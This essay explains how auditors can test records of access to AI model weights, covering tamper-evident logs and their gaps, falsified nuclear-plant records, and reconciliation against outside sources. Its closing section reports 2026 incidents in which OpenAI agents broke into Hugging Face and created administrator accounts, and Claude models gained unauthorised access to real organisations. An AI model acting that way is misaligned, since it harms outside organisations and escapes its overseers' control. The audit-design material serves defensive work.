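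Somebody also has to compare the hashes. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the people running a log know that nobody will ever check a particular hash, they can tamper with the entries it covers. They suggest that independent accounting firms could run systems that check their clients' logs, and that random checks could keep the work manageable. Random checks are much better at catching repeated tampering than a single act. Suppose each act can be detected from only one hash, a different one each time, and the auditor checks a random tenth of the hashes. Someone who tampers twenty times has about a 12% chance of escaping detection, while someone who tampers once has a 90% chance. A single deletion may be enough to hide a theft of weights, so the auditor should check every lodged root against the one before it. Consistency proofs are small enough to make this practical.

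### Why a tamper-evident log can still mislead

A company with such a log may argue that the auditor can rely on it to show who had access to the weights. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Every access to the weights produced an entry.
2. Each entry was true when it entered the log.
3. Nobody changed an entry before a lodged hash covered it.
4. Everyone who checks the log sees the same log.
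5. Nobody has changed an entry since a lodged hash covered it.

Inclusion and consistency proofs establish only that nobody has changed the entries since they were lodged. The company needs other evidence for the rest of its argument.

If an administrator turns off logging before reading the weight files, the tree will have no entry for the access and no gap to show that one is missing. Certificate Transparency is meant to encourage logging by having browsers eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log. A storage system could similarly refuse to open the weight files until the log returns a signed receipt, but an administrator who could bypass the storage system could also bypass this check.

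Entries can also be false from the start, as with the engineer who wrote "debugging". Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a dishonest user "could insert garbage" into the log they designed. Their design ensures only that nobody can later hide or change what the user inserted.

Changes made before entries are hashed are harder to notice because the log still works as designed. Suppose the storage system writes its events to an ordinary file, and the company hashes the file into the tree every hour. An administrator reads the weights at 14:05 and at 14:20 deletes the line recording it. At 15:00 the software hashes the remaining lines, and from then on the tree protects the false version. An auditor should ask how long entries wait before hashing and who can edit them during that time. Similarly, an intruder who takes over the logging machine in March can decide what the log records from then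 on, although entries under a root lodged in February are safe.

A company can also show different logs to different readers. It might keep one log that records the administrator's reading of the weights for its own security team, and another that omits it for the auditor. Each log has its own root, and its proofs all verify against that root. Laurie and colleagues concede that this could defeat their checks and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors and users exchange the roots they have received, or that the log's operator publish them. Two different roots for the same log at the same size would expose the deception. A company's only auditor has nobody to compare roots with, so the company should also publish its roots or lodge them with a second body.

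The log can still reveal changes made after the company lodges a root. Suppose an administrator copied the weights on Monday, the log recorded the access accurately, and the company lodged a root on Tuesday evening. The administrator cannot then remove the entry on Friday without detection. The auditor should obtain the root before telling the company which entries to test, because otherwise the company could alter those entries before providing the root.

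### False measurements at British Nuclear Fuels

In 1999 British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, admitted that workers at its Sellafield site had falsified quality records for reactor fuel pellets made of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Customers for the fuel included Kansai Electric, a Japanese power company. A machine measured the diameter of every pellet and rejected those of the wrong size. Workers then measured a small sample again by hand, according to a BNFL statement that Nuclear Engineering International quoted at the time. The false records came from this manual check.

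*The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry* describes how workers copied spreadsheets of earlier measurements and changed the lot and batch numbers, so that each copy looked like the record of a new check. Hashing the spreadsheets would not have exposed this, because a worker could have submitted a copied sheet's hash immediately after saving it, and the sheet would have passed every integrity test as long as it wasn't changed afterward.

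Copied measurements leave a pattern because they repeat those of another lot. Suppose that two readings from different pellets agree by chance one time in five. The chance that twenty readings in a row match the corresponding twenty from another lot is then 0.2 to the power of 20, or about one in 95 trillion. Even among 1,000 lots, which form 499,500 pairs, such a match would almost certainly mean copying. The one-in-five rate is invented, but a much higher rate would lead to the same conclusion if the match were longer. At one in two, a match across 100 readings would be even less likely. An auditor can run this comparison using only the company's own files.

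The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the British regulator, published its report on February 18, 2000. In the passages quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the inspectorate blamed a "systematic management failure" that had allowed various people to falsify the records. It could not establish a motive, but it listed the tedium of the work, the poor ergonomic design of the plant and the ease of manipulating the computer system as contributing factors. A summary by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet hostile to BNFL's management, said the report found that falsification had been routine since 1996 and that four of the five shifts were involved. A minister later told Parliament that the report made 15 recommendations that BNFL had to meet (Hansard, 2001).

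Early accounts understated the extent of the falsification. In 1999 Nuclear Engineering International reported that it did not affect the fuel already on its way to Japan. In May 2000 a minister told Parliament that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard, 2000). Critics who analysed measurements released in Japan argued that the inspectorate had missed other kinds of falsification. When an auditor finds one copied record, the company's first estimate of how many others exist is therefore a poor basis for deciding where to stop looking.

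The inspectorate concluded that the fuel was safe because the automatic check had already measured every pellet. *The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry* warns, however, that pellets of unknown size could have had serious consequences in a reactor. The inspectorate's argument is stronger if the automatic measurements were sound, since they did not depend on the workers' spreadsheets. The automatic check may also help explain why workers treated the manual check as a formality.

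A periodic review of weight access is at similar risk because the work is repetitive, reviewers usually find nothing, and they may assume that automatic expiry has already removed the accounts that matter. A manager who copies last quarter's decisions and changes the date is doing what the Sellafield workers did. The auditor can compare successive reviews for decisions about people who had already left the company, or for typing errors repeated in the same places.

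Inspectors still find invented records by spotting duplicates. *HSE issues safety alert on radiograph duplication and falsification* (BINDT, 2024) reports a warning from Britain's Health and Safety Executive about the construction of a large steam boiler, which involved hundreds of welds and thousands of X-ray images. An inspector noticed that some of the images were duplicates, and further investigation uncovered large-scale falsification.

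Pattern tests work best against people who copied to save effort. A careful forger would vary the wording and the times, which software can now do with almost no effort. Repetition can also be innocent, since twenty engineers with the same routine task may all pick the same reason from a menu. The auditor should treat a pattern as a reason to look at other evidence, such as whether the approver was at work that day.

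### The allegations against Delve

Companies increasingly use software to collect the evidence for their security audits, which raises the question of who writes the records. Delve sells a service of this kind to companies preparing for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess how a company protects its customers' data, and for certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard.

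In the 2026 Substack post *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver accused the firm Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. The writer alleged that customers had to choose between adopting this evidence and doing mostly manual work. The writer also claimed that Delve generated identical reports for all its clients, that it in effect did the auditors' job, and that the reports contained false claims of independent verification.

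Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Delve later wrote that it "does not fake evidence" and does not sign audit reports, and that its templates help customers organise their evidence. It also accused the writer of fabricating claims, choosing screenshots selectively and taking data out of context.

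Delve's point about templates reasonably answers some of the accusations. Two companies that follow the same standard may well have almost identical password policies, and nobody would learn much from the resemblance. But templates would not explain identical records of particular events. Minutes of a board meeting should reflect who attended and what they discussed, so matching minutes from two unrelated companies would need another explanation.

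An auditor who receives ready-made evidence from any such service can ask when the customer first opened the document and what the customer changed. For meeting minutes, the auditor can also ask a director what the board decided, or look for the invitation in the attendees' calendars. If a review of weight access marked accounts for removal, the identity system should show that someone revoked them.

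## Whether a genuine record describes what happened

A record can also mislead when nobody meant to falsify it. Suppose a manager approves a request for weight access without reading it. The ticket system correctly stores the manager's name and the time, and nobody changes the entry afterwards. The record has integrity but is inaccurate in one respect, because anyone who relies on it will assume the manager considered the request.

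An approval record is accurate if the person it names had the authority to decide, knew the relevant facts, and considered the request before access began. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so the auditor needs separate evidence for each.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that bears on it | How a genuine form can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The named person decided | Sign-in log for the approver's account | An assistant approves from the manager's unlocked laptop |
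| That person had authority | The access policy and list of approvers in force that day | The approver changed jobs in May but stayed on the list |
| That person knew the facts | The ticket's edit history | The engineer adds another model to the request after the approval |
| That person considered the request | Time spent on the ticket, the approver's questions, earlier refusals, interviews | The manager approves from an email alert without opening the ticket |
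| The decision came before access | Time of approval and time of the first reading of the files | The engineer reads the files at noon and files the request at four |

Whether an approver considered a request is the hardest part to establish, because no system records it. The auditor has to infer it from traces such as the approver's questions, and an approver who asked a sharp question about one request may have approved the next ten without considering them.

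### Ordinary ways a genuine form misleads

An approver who trusts the people asking has little reason to read every request closely. If the ticket system records when the approver opened a request, an approval four seconds later suggests that nobody read a three-paragraph justification. A gap of an hour is only weak evidence that someone did, since the approver may have left the ticket open over lunch. Refusals are a little evidence that an approver reads requests, but a manager who has approved 200 in a row may never have read one, or may have a team that asks only when it needs to.

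Some tickets are written after the access they request. An engineer fixing an urgent fault at night may read the weights first and write the request in the morning. This can happen only if the engineer already has permission or an administrator can create grants by hand, because a system that waits for approval would have refused access. The approver can no longer prevent the access, so even a careful review is worth less than one done beforehand. If the engineer types the date on the form, it may be the date of the access rather than the date of the request, so the auditor should ask for the creation time that the software recorded.

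An engineer who needs the same files every week will probably paste in last week's reason, and the approver will soon recognise the wording and skip it. Suppose the reason is moving a model to new chips, and the team finished that work in April. The same reason on a June request would no longer be true. The auditor can discover this by comparing the request with the project's schedule, which is more useful here than counting how often a phrase recurs.

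When several people share an account, the access log correctly shows the account but not which person used it. Service accounts cause a similar problem, because the approval names an engineer while the log shows that a scheduled program read the files. The auditor then has to trace the program back to whoever started it or last changed its instructions. Anyone who can change those instructions may be able to reach the weights without being named in an approval.

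Approvers who report to the requester may read the whole request, have doubts, and approve it anyway because the requester decides their pay. Their forms look like everyone else's, so the auditor needs to know who reported to whom on the day of the approval. Banning such approvals can leave a small team without an informed approver, since the requester's subordinates may be the only other people who understand the technical reason for the request.

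Reviewers tend to confirm every permission in a periodic review because they will hear within hours if they remove access that someone needed, but will probably hear nothing if they leave unneeded access in place. A reviewer who confirms 250 permissions in twelve minutes spends about three seconds on each. That could be enough for familiar names, but it leaves no time to ask whether anyone's job has changed.

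### Inspection rounds at American nuclear plants

Operators at a nuclear plant walk set routes during their shifts, check the equipment and note its condition in a log. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, requires these records to be complete and accurate. For years a supervisor reading a log, much like an auditor reading approval forms, saw a signature next to each item and no sign of anything wrong.

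The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a notice to all plant operators, describes a check of one record against another. On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the security department's computer records of key-card entries. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against some areas whose doors had no record of him going in. The company set up a review team, which checked records back to the start of full-power operation and found more discrepancies, some involving licensed operators.

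Other plants then ran the same comparison. Random checks at Haddam Neck found nothing. At Millstone, they showed that several operators had logged rounds they had not completed, and the company extended the check to every operator in that role. Oyster Creek was already randomly comparing door records with logged rounds and found several more. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost their job, several resigned and several were suspended. The notice doesn't give the number of false entries at any of these plants.

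The agency next had its inspectors check plants nationwide. The NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993) reports that approximately 30 sites had at least one mismatch between the door records and the logs; in a press release two days later, the NRC (1993) wrote "at least 30". The figure cannot be turned into a rate of false entries because, as the agency warned, plants differed in how many areas had computerised doors and how many rounds they checked, and some had greatly enlarged their checks after finding a problem.

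The comparison worked because the door system's record of who entered the area didn't depend on the person who signed the log. The security department ran the system for its own purposes, and the operator created an entry by going through the door. To make a false log match the door record, he would have had to either get someone to alter the security computer or walk to the area, where he would have had little reason not to do the inspection.

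A missing door entry does not prove that a log is false, because two operators may go through on one card or a reader may fail. Before concluding that nobody entered, the investigator has to establish that the door reliably recorded everyone who went through and that the area had no other entrance.

The 1993 letter also gives reasons why people signed for rounds they had not made. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. Operators who had to make several rounds in a shift were often rigorous on the first and much less so on the next. At one plant, managers found that operators could not reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to change in and out of protective clothing so often. The NRC issued violation notices to the companies with logging violations but did not fine them, because the companies had found the problems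 and disciplined the staff themselves.

An auditor of weight access can ask approvers what they think their approval means. If half of them answer "I know this person", the forms are evidence that approvers know the requesters, and disciplining one careless approver will not fix the problem. A company that gives a reviewer an hour to check 250 permissions has created the same problem as the plant that assigned impossible rounds.

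#### Later enforcement cases

False rounds continued after 1993. At Waterford 3 in Louisiana, contract workers had to make hourly fire patrols. A security officer noticed that a door alarm had not gone off as it usually did during the patrols, and asked the workers about it. The company then checked the card readers and found numerous patrols that had been recorded but never made, according to a letter from the agency quoted in the Herald-Guide's *Waterford 3 contractors falsified inspection records*.

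The NRC's *Closed Meeting with Waterford Steam Electric Station* (2016) reports that the falsification lasted "at least 10 months", and the NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (2016) attributes the missed patrols to seven people. An hourly patrol comes due about 7,300 times in ten months. Nobody would check that many by eye, but a computer can match them all against card records in seconds. Supervision had not helped. The Herald-Guide's *Entergy not penalized for falsified inspections* reports that a supervisor at Entergy, the plant's operator, received information about suspected wrongdoing and wilfully failed to act on it.

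Between August and October 2016, at least 13 operators at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia logged rounds they had not completed. They recorded equipment status and housekeeping conditions for areas they never entered, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. The NRC (2018) proposed a $145,000 penalty, though it found no actual safety consequences and knew of no equipment fault that the operators had missed.

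Three operators at Entergy's Grand Gulf plant did the same between February and December 2016, and Entergy reported the misconduct itself. With Entergy's agreement, the NRC (2018) ordered the company to find out why its corrective actions for wilful violations since 2009 had not fully worked. A company's statement that it has retrained its staff is therefore a poor reason to skip the comparison next time.

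The order also covered Entergy's River Bend plant. The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2021) recounts that on September 1, 2019, a shift manager stuck a bright yellow placard on one of three alarm panels there as a test. On a round with a trainee, a senior operator walked past the panels, pointed towards them with his head turned away and called out their numbers. Assuming that the senior operator had checked the panels, the trainee logged all three as satisfactory. Neither had seen the placard. Both were inside the control building, so a record of who entered it would have supported the false log.

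Two people were on the round at River Bend, and each relied on the other. Two-party approval of weight access can fail in the same way if the engineer assumes the approver will catch any problem and the approver assumes the engineer has thought the request through.

Two other River Bend cases in the same NRC letter resemble problems with approval records. In March 2020 a senior reactor operator signed out a key to a room with sensitive digital equipment and gave it to a maintenance supervisor who was not allowed to have it. The operator told an investigator that schedule pressure had influenced him. The sign-out correctly showed who took the key, but someone else opened the door, as can happen with a shared account. In 2018 an exam supervisor thought he had lost a technician's answers, so he wrote new ones and lied to the technician to get a signature on a fresh cover sheet. The signature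 was real, but the technician did not know what was underneath it. In September 2021 the NRC issued a violation notice for all three cases and proposed a $150,000 penalty, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

### Comparing approvals with other records

An auditor of weight access can check approval records against other systems that record some of the same events without depending on the approver. The most useful comparison is between the time of each approval and the time the engineer first read the files.

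Take the 40 requests in half a year from the earlier example. Suppose that in 37 of them the first reading came between 3 and 90 minutes after the approval. In the other three, the log shows the reading *before* the approval, by 4, 25 and 190 minutes. Three late approvals would be a serious finding, but each may have an innocent explanation:

- The storage system's clock may have been five minutes slow. The reading that seemed to come 4 minutes early would then have come a minute after the approval. A slow clock cannot explain the other two, and it should have affected every reading made at about that time, which the auditor can check against the company's clock-synchronisation records.
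- The reading that came 25 minutes early may fall under an emergency procedure that lets an on-call engineer act first. In that case there should be an alert or an incident ticket from before the reading, and whatever later review the procedure requires. If the team invokes the procedure every week, the auditor should ask why.
- The reading that came 190 minutes early may belong to a previous approval that had not yet expired. The identity system should show the older grant, and the older request should cover the same files.

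Time zones cause larger errors. A ticket system may show California time while the storage log uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead in summer. If the auditor forgets to convert, all the summer gaps will be wrong by the same seven hours, a mistake that is easy to spot in a batch of requests but not in a single one.

The auditor can also check whether the approver could have approved the request. Suppose a manager's account approved a request at 10:20, but the manager's calendar shows a flight from nine until three. Someone else may have used the account, or the manager may have approved by phone from the plane or taken a later flight without updating the calendar. Some companies let a deputy approve, but the record should then name the deputy. A missing sign-in at 10:20 means little if the manager had been signed in since the morning. The calendar is also weaker evidence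 than the nuclear door records because the manager can edit it. Badge records kept by the office's landlord are closer in strength to the door records, though they don't help with approvals made from home.

To test the stated purpose, the auditor compares it with the files that the account read. In the opening example, the engineer's request was to find out why a model behaves differently on a new chip. That engineer would normally read all of the model's weight files, because the model cannot run without them, so reading them all is not suspicious. It is harder to explain by the request why the account would read an unrelated model's files, or read the same files again at midnight from a machine without the new chip. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as the engineer comparing the model with an older version or a tool opening every file in the folder. The tool's settings and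 a rerun of the same job should show whether the tool does that.

None of these comparisons shows whether the approver thought about the request. The auditor can test this by adapting the yellow placard test. With the agreement of a senior manager outside the security team, the auditor adds a made-up account with no real access behind it to the next periodic review and sees whether the reviewer questions it. Catching one planted account is weak evidence that the reviewer checks carefully. A reviewer who properly checks only seven accounts in ten has a 70% chance of noticing one planted account, but a 17% chance of noticing all five if the auditor scatters five through the list. A reviewer who misses one may have been careless, or may have recognised the test and ignored it, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion.

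Interviews come last because they work better once the auditor has the other records. Auditing standards rank asking staff as the weakest method, but interviews can reveal what an approver knew. The auditor can ask the engineer and the approver separately what the access was for, before either has reread the ticket. Recent requests make a fairer test, because an approver may simply have forgotten one from five months ago. At River Bend, the senior operator admitted to an investigator that he had not watched the trainee closely. But at Waterford, the Herald-Guide reports, a contractor's manager wilfully gave incomplete and inaccurate information to a plant officer who was investigating one of the workers.

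### Intentions and later conduct

Suppose a request passes all these tests. The right person read, understood and approved it before the engineer opened the files, and the engineer read only the files the task needed. The record is accurate, but it does not show what the engineer meant to do with the weights.

A careful approval is evidence of an employee's intentions only to the extent that dishonest requests look different from honest ones. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which four come from people who plan to take a copy. Suppose careful approvers refuse half of the dishonest requests, because the stated reasons are unconvincing, and 2% of the honest ones. They approve 2 dishonest requests and about 976 honest ones, so the share of dishonest requests falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. Now suppose all four people have real tasks that need the weights. Approvers then have no more reason to refuse their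 requests than the honest ones, and the share stays at 0.4% however carefully they read. Employees who work with the weights every day are closer to the second case, because they will usually have a real task to cite.

An engineer who loads a model to test it and one who loads it to copy it may produce the same entry in the access log, because both begin by reading the files. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence of where the data went next, such as records of transfers out of the protected environment.

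People's intentions can also change after their access is approved. An engineer may ask for the weights in good faith, put a working copy on a test machine as the approval allows, and finish the work. If the engineer takes that copy three weeks later, after a dispute with a manager, the approval record is still accurate.

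## Whether every access is in the record

If the engineer takes the working copy from the test machine, the access log may have no entry for the theft, because the log covers only the storage system that holds the original files. The log can therefore be incomplete even if every entry in it is genuine and true.

A record is complete if it contains every event that should be in it, so the auditor has to decide which events those are before opening it. A record of weight access should include every time during the audit period that a person's or program's account read, copied or changed the weight files on any machine that held them. A company's log may cover the main storage system but not the test machines, in which case it can be complete for that system and still leave out much of what the auditor needs.

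A missing entry, unlike a suspicious one, gives an auditor nothing to question, so the auditor can detect the omission only from a trace of the same event somewhere else.

### Which record the auditor starts from

An auditor can compare approval forms, grants and access logs in either direction. An auditor who starts from the forms takes an approved request, finds the grant that followed it and checks what the account read. This tests whether the company carried out its approvals properly, and can reveal a grant that covered the wrong files or outlasted the approved period. An auditor who starts from the logs takes a reading session, finds the grant that allowed it and looks for the approval form. This tests whether anyone approved the access.

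Both tests use the same three records, and an audit report could describe either of them as "comparing approvals with access logs". Their results can be very different, as in this invented quarter at one company:

| Record | Total | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved request forms | 400 | 396 led to a grant | 4 went unused |
| Grants in the identity system | 412 | 396 match a form | 16 have no form |
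| Reading sessions in the access log | 5,000 | 4,900 fall under an approved grant | 60 fall under a grant with no form, and 40 under no grant |

Suppose the auditor starts from the forms and checks all 400 against the identity system. In 396 cases, the system has a grant for the right account, files and period. In the other four, the engineers never took up the access, perhaps because someone cancelled the work. The auditor correctly finds no breach in this test.

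Now suppose the auditor starts from the 5,000 reading sessions and can trace 4,900 of them back to a form. Nobody approved the other 100 sessions (2%) through the procedure, even though the company's forms are all in order.

An auditor short of time might compare only the forms and the grants, because those lists are much shorter than the log. That comparison finds the 16 grants without a form and leads to the 60 sessions under them, but it misses the other 40 sessions, which had no grant. Comparing only the totals is worse. Subtracting the 400 forms from the 412 grants suggests 12 unapproved grants instead of 16, because four of the forms have no matching grant.

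#### Explaining the hundred sessions

Reconciliation also requires an explanation for every difference. Suppose the company looks into the 100 sessions and gives the auditor these answers:

| Sessions | The company's explanation | What the auditor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 38, under 11 grants | An administrator extended grants by hand after the approved period ended | Who asked for the extensions, and why nobody filed a new request |
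| 22, under 5 grants | A team leader agreed to a new testing program's access in a chat message | Whether the message came before the access, and whether the team leader had the authority |
| 26, under no grant | A backup program runs twice a week with a permission older than the current access system | Where the backups go, and who can read them |
| 9, under no grant | Engineers opened the files under a valid grant and kept them open after it expired | Whether the system ever closes an open session |
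| 5, under no grant | A storage administrator was doing "maintenance" one evening | What the maintenance was, and whether any other record mentions it |

The auditor should count all 100 sessions as exceptions, because none of these answers makes an unapproved session approved. But the answers help the auditor decide what to examine next. The nine overlong sessions suggest a software flaw that probably affects everyone. The backups mean there is another copy of the weights, which needs its own access log. The administrator's five sessions are the smallest group, but they deserve the most attention because the company gave only a one-word explanation for them.

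The auditor should also test the harmless-sounding explanations. If the backup program runs on Tuesdays and Fridays at two in the morning, the record should show 26 sessions in a 13-week quarter, all starting at about that time. A session at four on a Wednesday afternoon needs another explanation, even if the account has "backup" in its name.

### Whether the log itself has gaps

The figure of 100 is a minimum, because the auditor could start only from sessions in the log. The methods described earlier can make the log much harder to alter, but they don't make it more complete. The auditor therefore needs ways to test the log for missing events.

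An auditor can test whether the log is complete by arranging some accesses and looking for them in it. With a senior manager's agreement, the auditor has a harmless test file in the same storage as the weights read 20 times, using every type of account that can open files there: employee, service, emergency and administrator. If the log contains only 18 of the reads, the auditor can see from the two missing ones which types of account it fails to cover. The test does not check machines or accounts that nobody thought to include.

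The auditor could have someone open a honeypot, a decoy file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, and check that the log recorded the access and that an alert reached a person. Some companies already have such files. Anthropic, for example, lists honeypots among its monitoring measures.

The auditor can also compare the number of entries in the log with the number expected. The company in the example averages about 55 reading sessions a day. Three working days with no recorded sessions would be strange unless the engineers were all away, and the auditor should ask whether logging had stopped.

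The missing filter records at Anthropic, mentioned earlier, show how large a gap this kind of check might catch. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on the affected platforms while the filter and its log were off. If the filter flagged one exchange in 100,000 elsewhere (an invented rate), a reviewer would expect about 1,330 flagged exchanges from these platforms. An empty list would then be good evidence of a recording fault, even though it looks like good behaviour at first.

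#### Estimating what is missing

If another log covers some of the same events, the auditor can estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose the cloud provider logged reads of the weight files for only the last ten weeks of the quarter. Its log has 4,080 sessions for those weeks. The company's log has 4,000, all of which also appear in the provider's log, so it captured about 98% of the sessions the provider recorded.

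If the company's log was equally reliable in the first three weeks, the estimated total for the quarter is

5,000 × 4,080 / 4,000 = 5,100.

About 100 sessions are then missing from the company's log. The auditor can identify 80 of them from the provider's log and check whether anyone approved them. The other 20 or so probably took place in the first three weeks, and neither log records them.

This estimate depends on the provider's log being complete for the weeks it covers. It therefore measures ordinary faults, such as a server that drops entries when busy. It is little help in judging whether someone could keep a session out of both logs, because such a session would not affect either total.

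### Outside data to match against the company's list

An auditor can look for events missing from the company's records by checking records that others keep for their own reasons. Landlords record who enters their buildings, and cloud providers record computer use to bill for it. Few of these records mention model weights, so the auditor has to match them against the company's own list of people, machines, copies and sessions.

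| Source | Who controls it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's log | The provider, though the customer may choose which events it records | Which account read which files, and when | The person using the account, and copies stored elsewhere |
| Data-centre and badge records | The landlord or data-centre operator, or the developer if it runs its own site | Who entered a building or machine room, and when | Remote access, and what people did inside |
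| Payroll leaver list | The finance department or an outside payroll firm | Who left the company, and on what date | Contractors, vendors' staff and employees who changed jobs internally |
| Inventory of stored copies | Usually the developer, though hosts can list the storage they provide | Where the company believes its copies, backups and older versions are | Copies that nobody registered |
| Compute accounts | The supplier that bills for the machines | Which accounts ran large jobs, and for how long | What the job was, and any use of the developer's own machines |
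| Bytes leaving the network | The developer's network team, with separate totals at its internet carrier or cloud provider | How much data left, when, and to which address | What the data was, and copies that left on a physical device |

Only some of these sources are independent in the sense defined earlier. The same type of record may be independent at one company but not at another. A source inside the company can still be useful if the people who control it have no access to the weights and no reason to protect those who do.

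#### Logs from the cloud provider

Before reading a cloud provider's log, the auditor should ask the provider which types of events it recorded and on which dates. Some providers automatically record changes to an account's settings but record when individual files are read only if the customer turns this on. A log may show no file reads in February because nobody opened the files or because nobody had turned on the recording.

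The provider's bills can reveal storage that the developer left off its list. If the developer has listed six storage areas that hold weights and the provider bills it for nine large enough to hold them, the other three need an explanation. They may well contain only training data, but someone other than their owner should check what they hold.

People may also reach a developer's machines through a provider or its staff. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on an outside cloud provider that hosted development machines for Fireworks, which sells AI systems and tools to other companies. On October 24 the intruders used the provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised job. Access gained this way doesn't go through the developer's request form, so an auditor of such a company would need the provider's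 records of access by its own administrators as well as by the customer.

#### Badge records and leaver lists

Badge records are most useful for work that someone has to do in person. If the data-centre operator recorded 31 entries to the room with the developer's machines, and the developer's visit list has 29, the auditor can ask who made the other two. Anthropic's security measures include guest management, so there may also be a visitor list to compare.

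An auditor can run a quick, clear test with a list of people who have left the company. Suppose 23 people left during the quarter, and the identity system shows that two of their accounts kept permission to read the weights after their owners' last day. If the access log has a session under one of those accounts six days after its owner left, the auditor can count it as improper access without having to settle whether the approval form was in order.

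Payroll is a good source for leaving dates because the company has its own reason to stop paying people who have left. The auditor needs the last day worked as well as the last day paid, since people may use up their holiday before they leave. Contractors are not on the payroll, so the auditor should ask the firms that supply them for the same dates.

#### Inventories of stored copies

A log covers only the places where the company has set up logging, so the auditor needs a list of every copy of the weights before relying on any log. The list should include backups, checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and copies on test machines and at hosting partners. Anthropic restricts where its staff may store files in the cloud, which should make such a list shorter and easier to check.

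In July 2026, OpenAI had difficulty listing all the copies of its own models. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems, it set out to lock down the weights of the whole family of models involved. By July 23 its staff had reported that the lockdown was complete. On July 29 they shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which they had identified only after the lockdown. OpenAI described it as "low-traffic", which may be why they overlooked it. Nobody has reported that anyone misused this checkpoint, but OpenAI missed it during an emergency, when it had strong reason to find every copy.

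An auditor can test an inventory of weight copies by searching storage for files of the right size and format. Starting from the host's list of storage is better than starting from the developer's, because a copy missing from the inventory may be in a location that is also missing from the developer's list.

#### Compute accounts

Storing a large model takes little more than disk space, but running it takes expensive chips. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs at least 2 terabytes of chip memory, or 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each. The supplier charges for those chips by the hour, so the auditor can match the supplier's bills against the company's list of approved jobs and ask about any large job that has no owner.

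This test could reveal an employee running the model on company machines for private purposes, or intruders running their own job, as happened at Fireworks. It would not reveal a thief who ran a stolen copy on machines outside the company, because the bill would go to someone else.

#### Bytes leaving the network

Sending the same 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) at the one gigabit per second assumed earlier takes about 4.4 hours. A version stored at one byte per parameter would take half as long, so the auditor needs to know the size of every version the company keeps.

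Whether such a transfer stands out depends on where the company measures its traffic. If the whole company sends out 60 terabytes a day, a 2-terabyte transfer adds about 3%, which could easily be normal variation. If the protected environment that holds the weights usually sends out 50 gigabytes a day, the same transfer is 40 times a normal day's traffic. The auditor should therefore ask for totals at the boundary of that environment and compare them with the cloud provider's or internet carrier's totals for the same days.

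Anthropic reported in May 2025 that introducing limits on outgoing data had forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. An auditor could ask for the list of permitted outgoing routes that this work produced, since traffic on any other route would need an explanation.

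### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Three incidents at AI developers in 2026 give some idea of how unauthorised activity gets discovered. None was a reported theft of model weights. In two, AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and in the third, outsiders used a model through an interface. The developers' own routine checks did not fully uncover any of them.

#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

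Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of its production systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, using software that sorts security signals with AI models. It then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the attacker as an autonomous AI system but did not identify whose it was.

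OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an automated alert notified OpenAI's staff of unusual activity on an internal server, but they had no sign yet that it was connected with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had in effect reconciled their records, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

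OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff linked it to a hacking test but advised that the test need not stop. On July 5 they found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its records contained evidence of the problem, so better logging alone would probably not have been enough.

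On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Like the 16 unapproved grants in the example, such accounts have no request forms, so an auditor who started from OpenAI's forms would not have found them.

A review can also miss events outside the period chosen for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later published an outside analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The warnings of June 27 and July 5 came before those dates.

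The total number of such incidents is in dispute. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which the state alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped control more than 80 times. That number depends on what counts as an escape. An auditor would learn more by asking for the state's list and matching it against OpenAI's own incident log than by comparing the totals.

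#### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. By July 24 staff had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before staff identified it.

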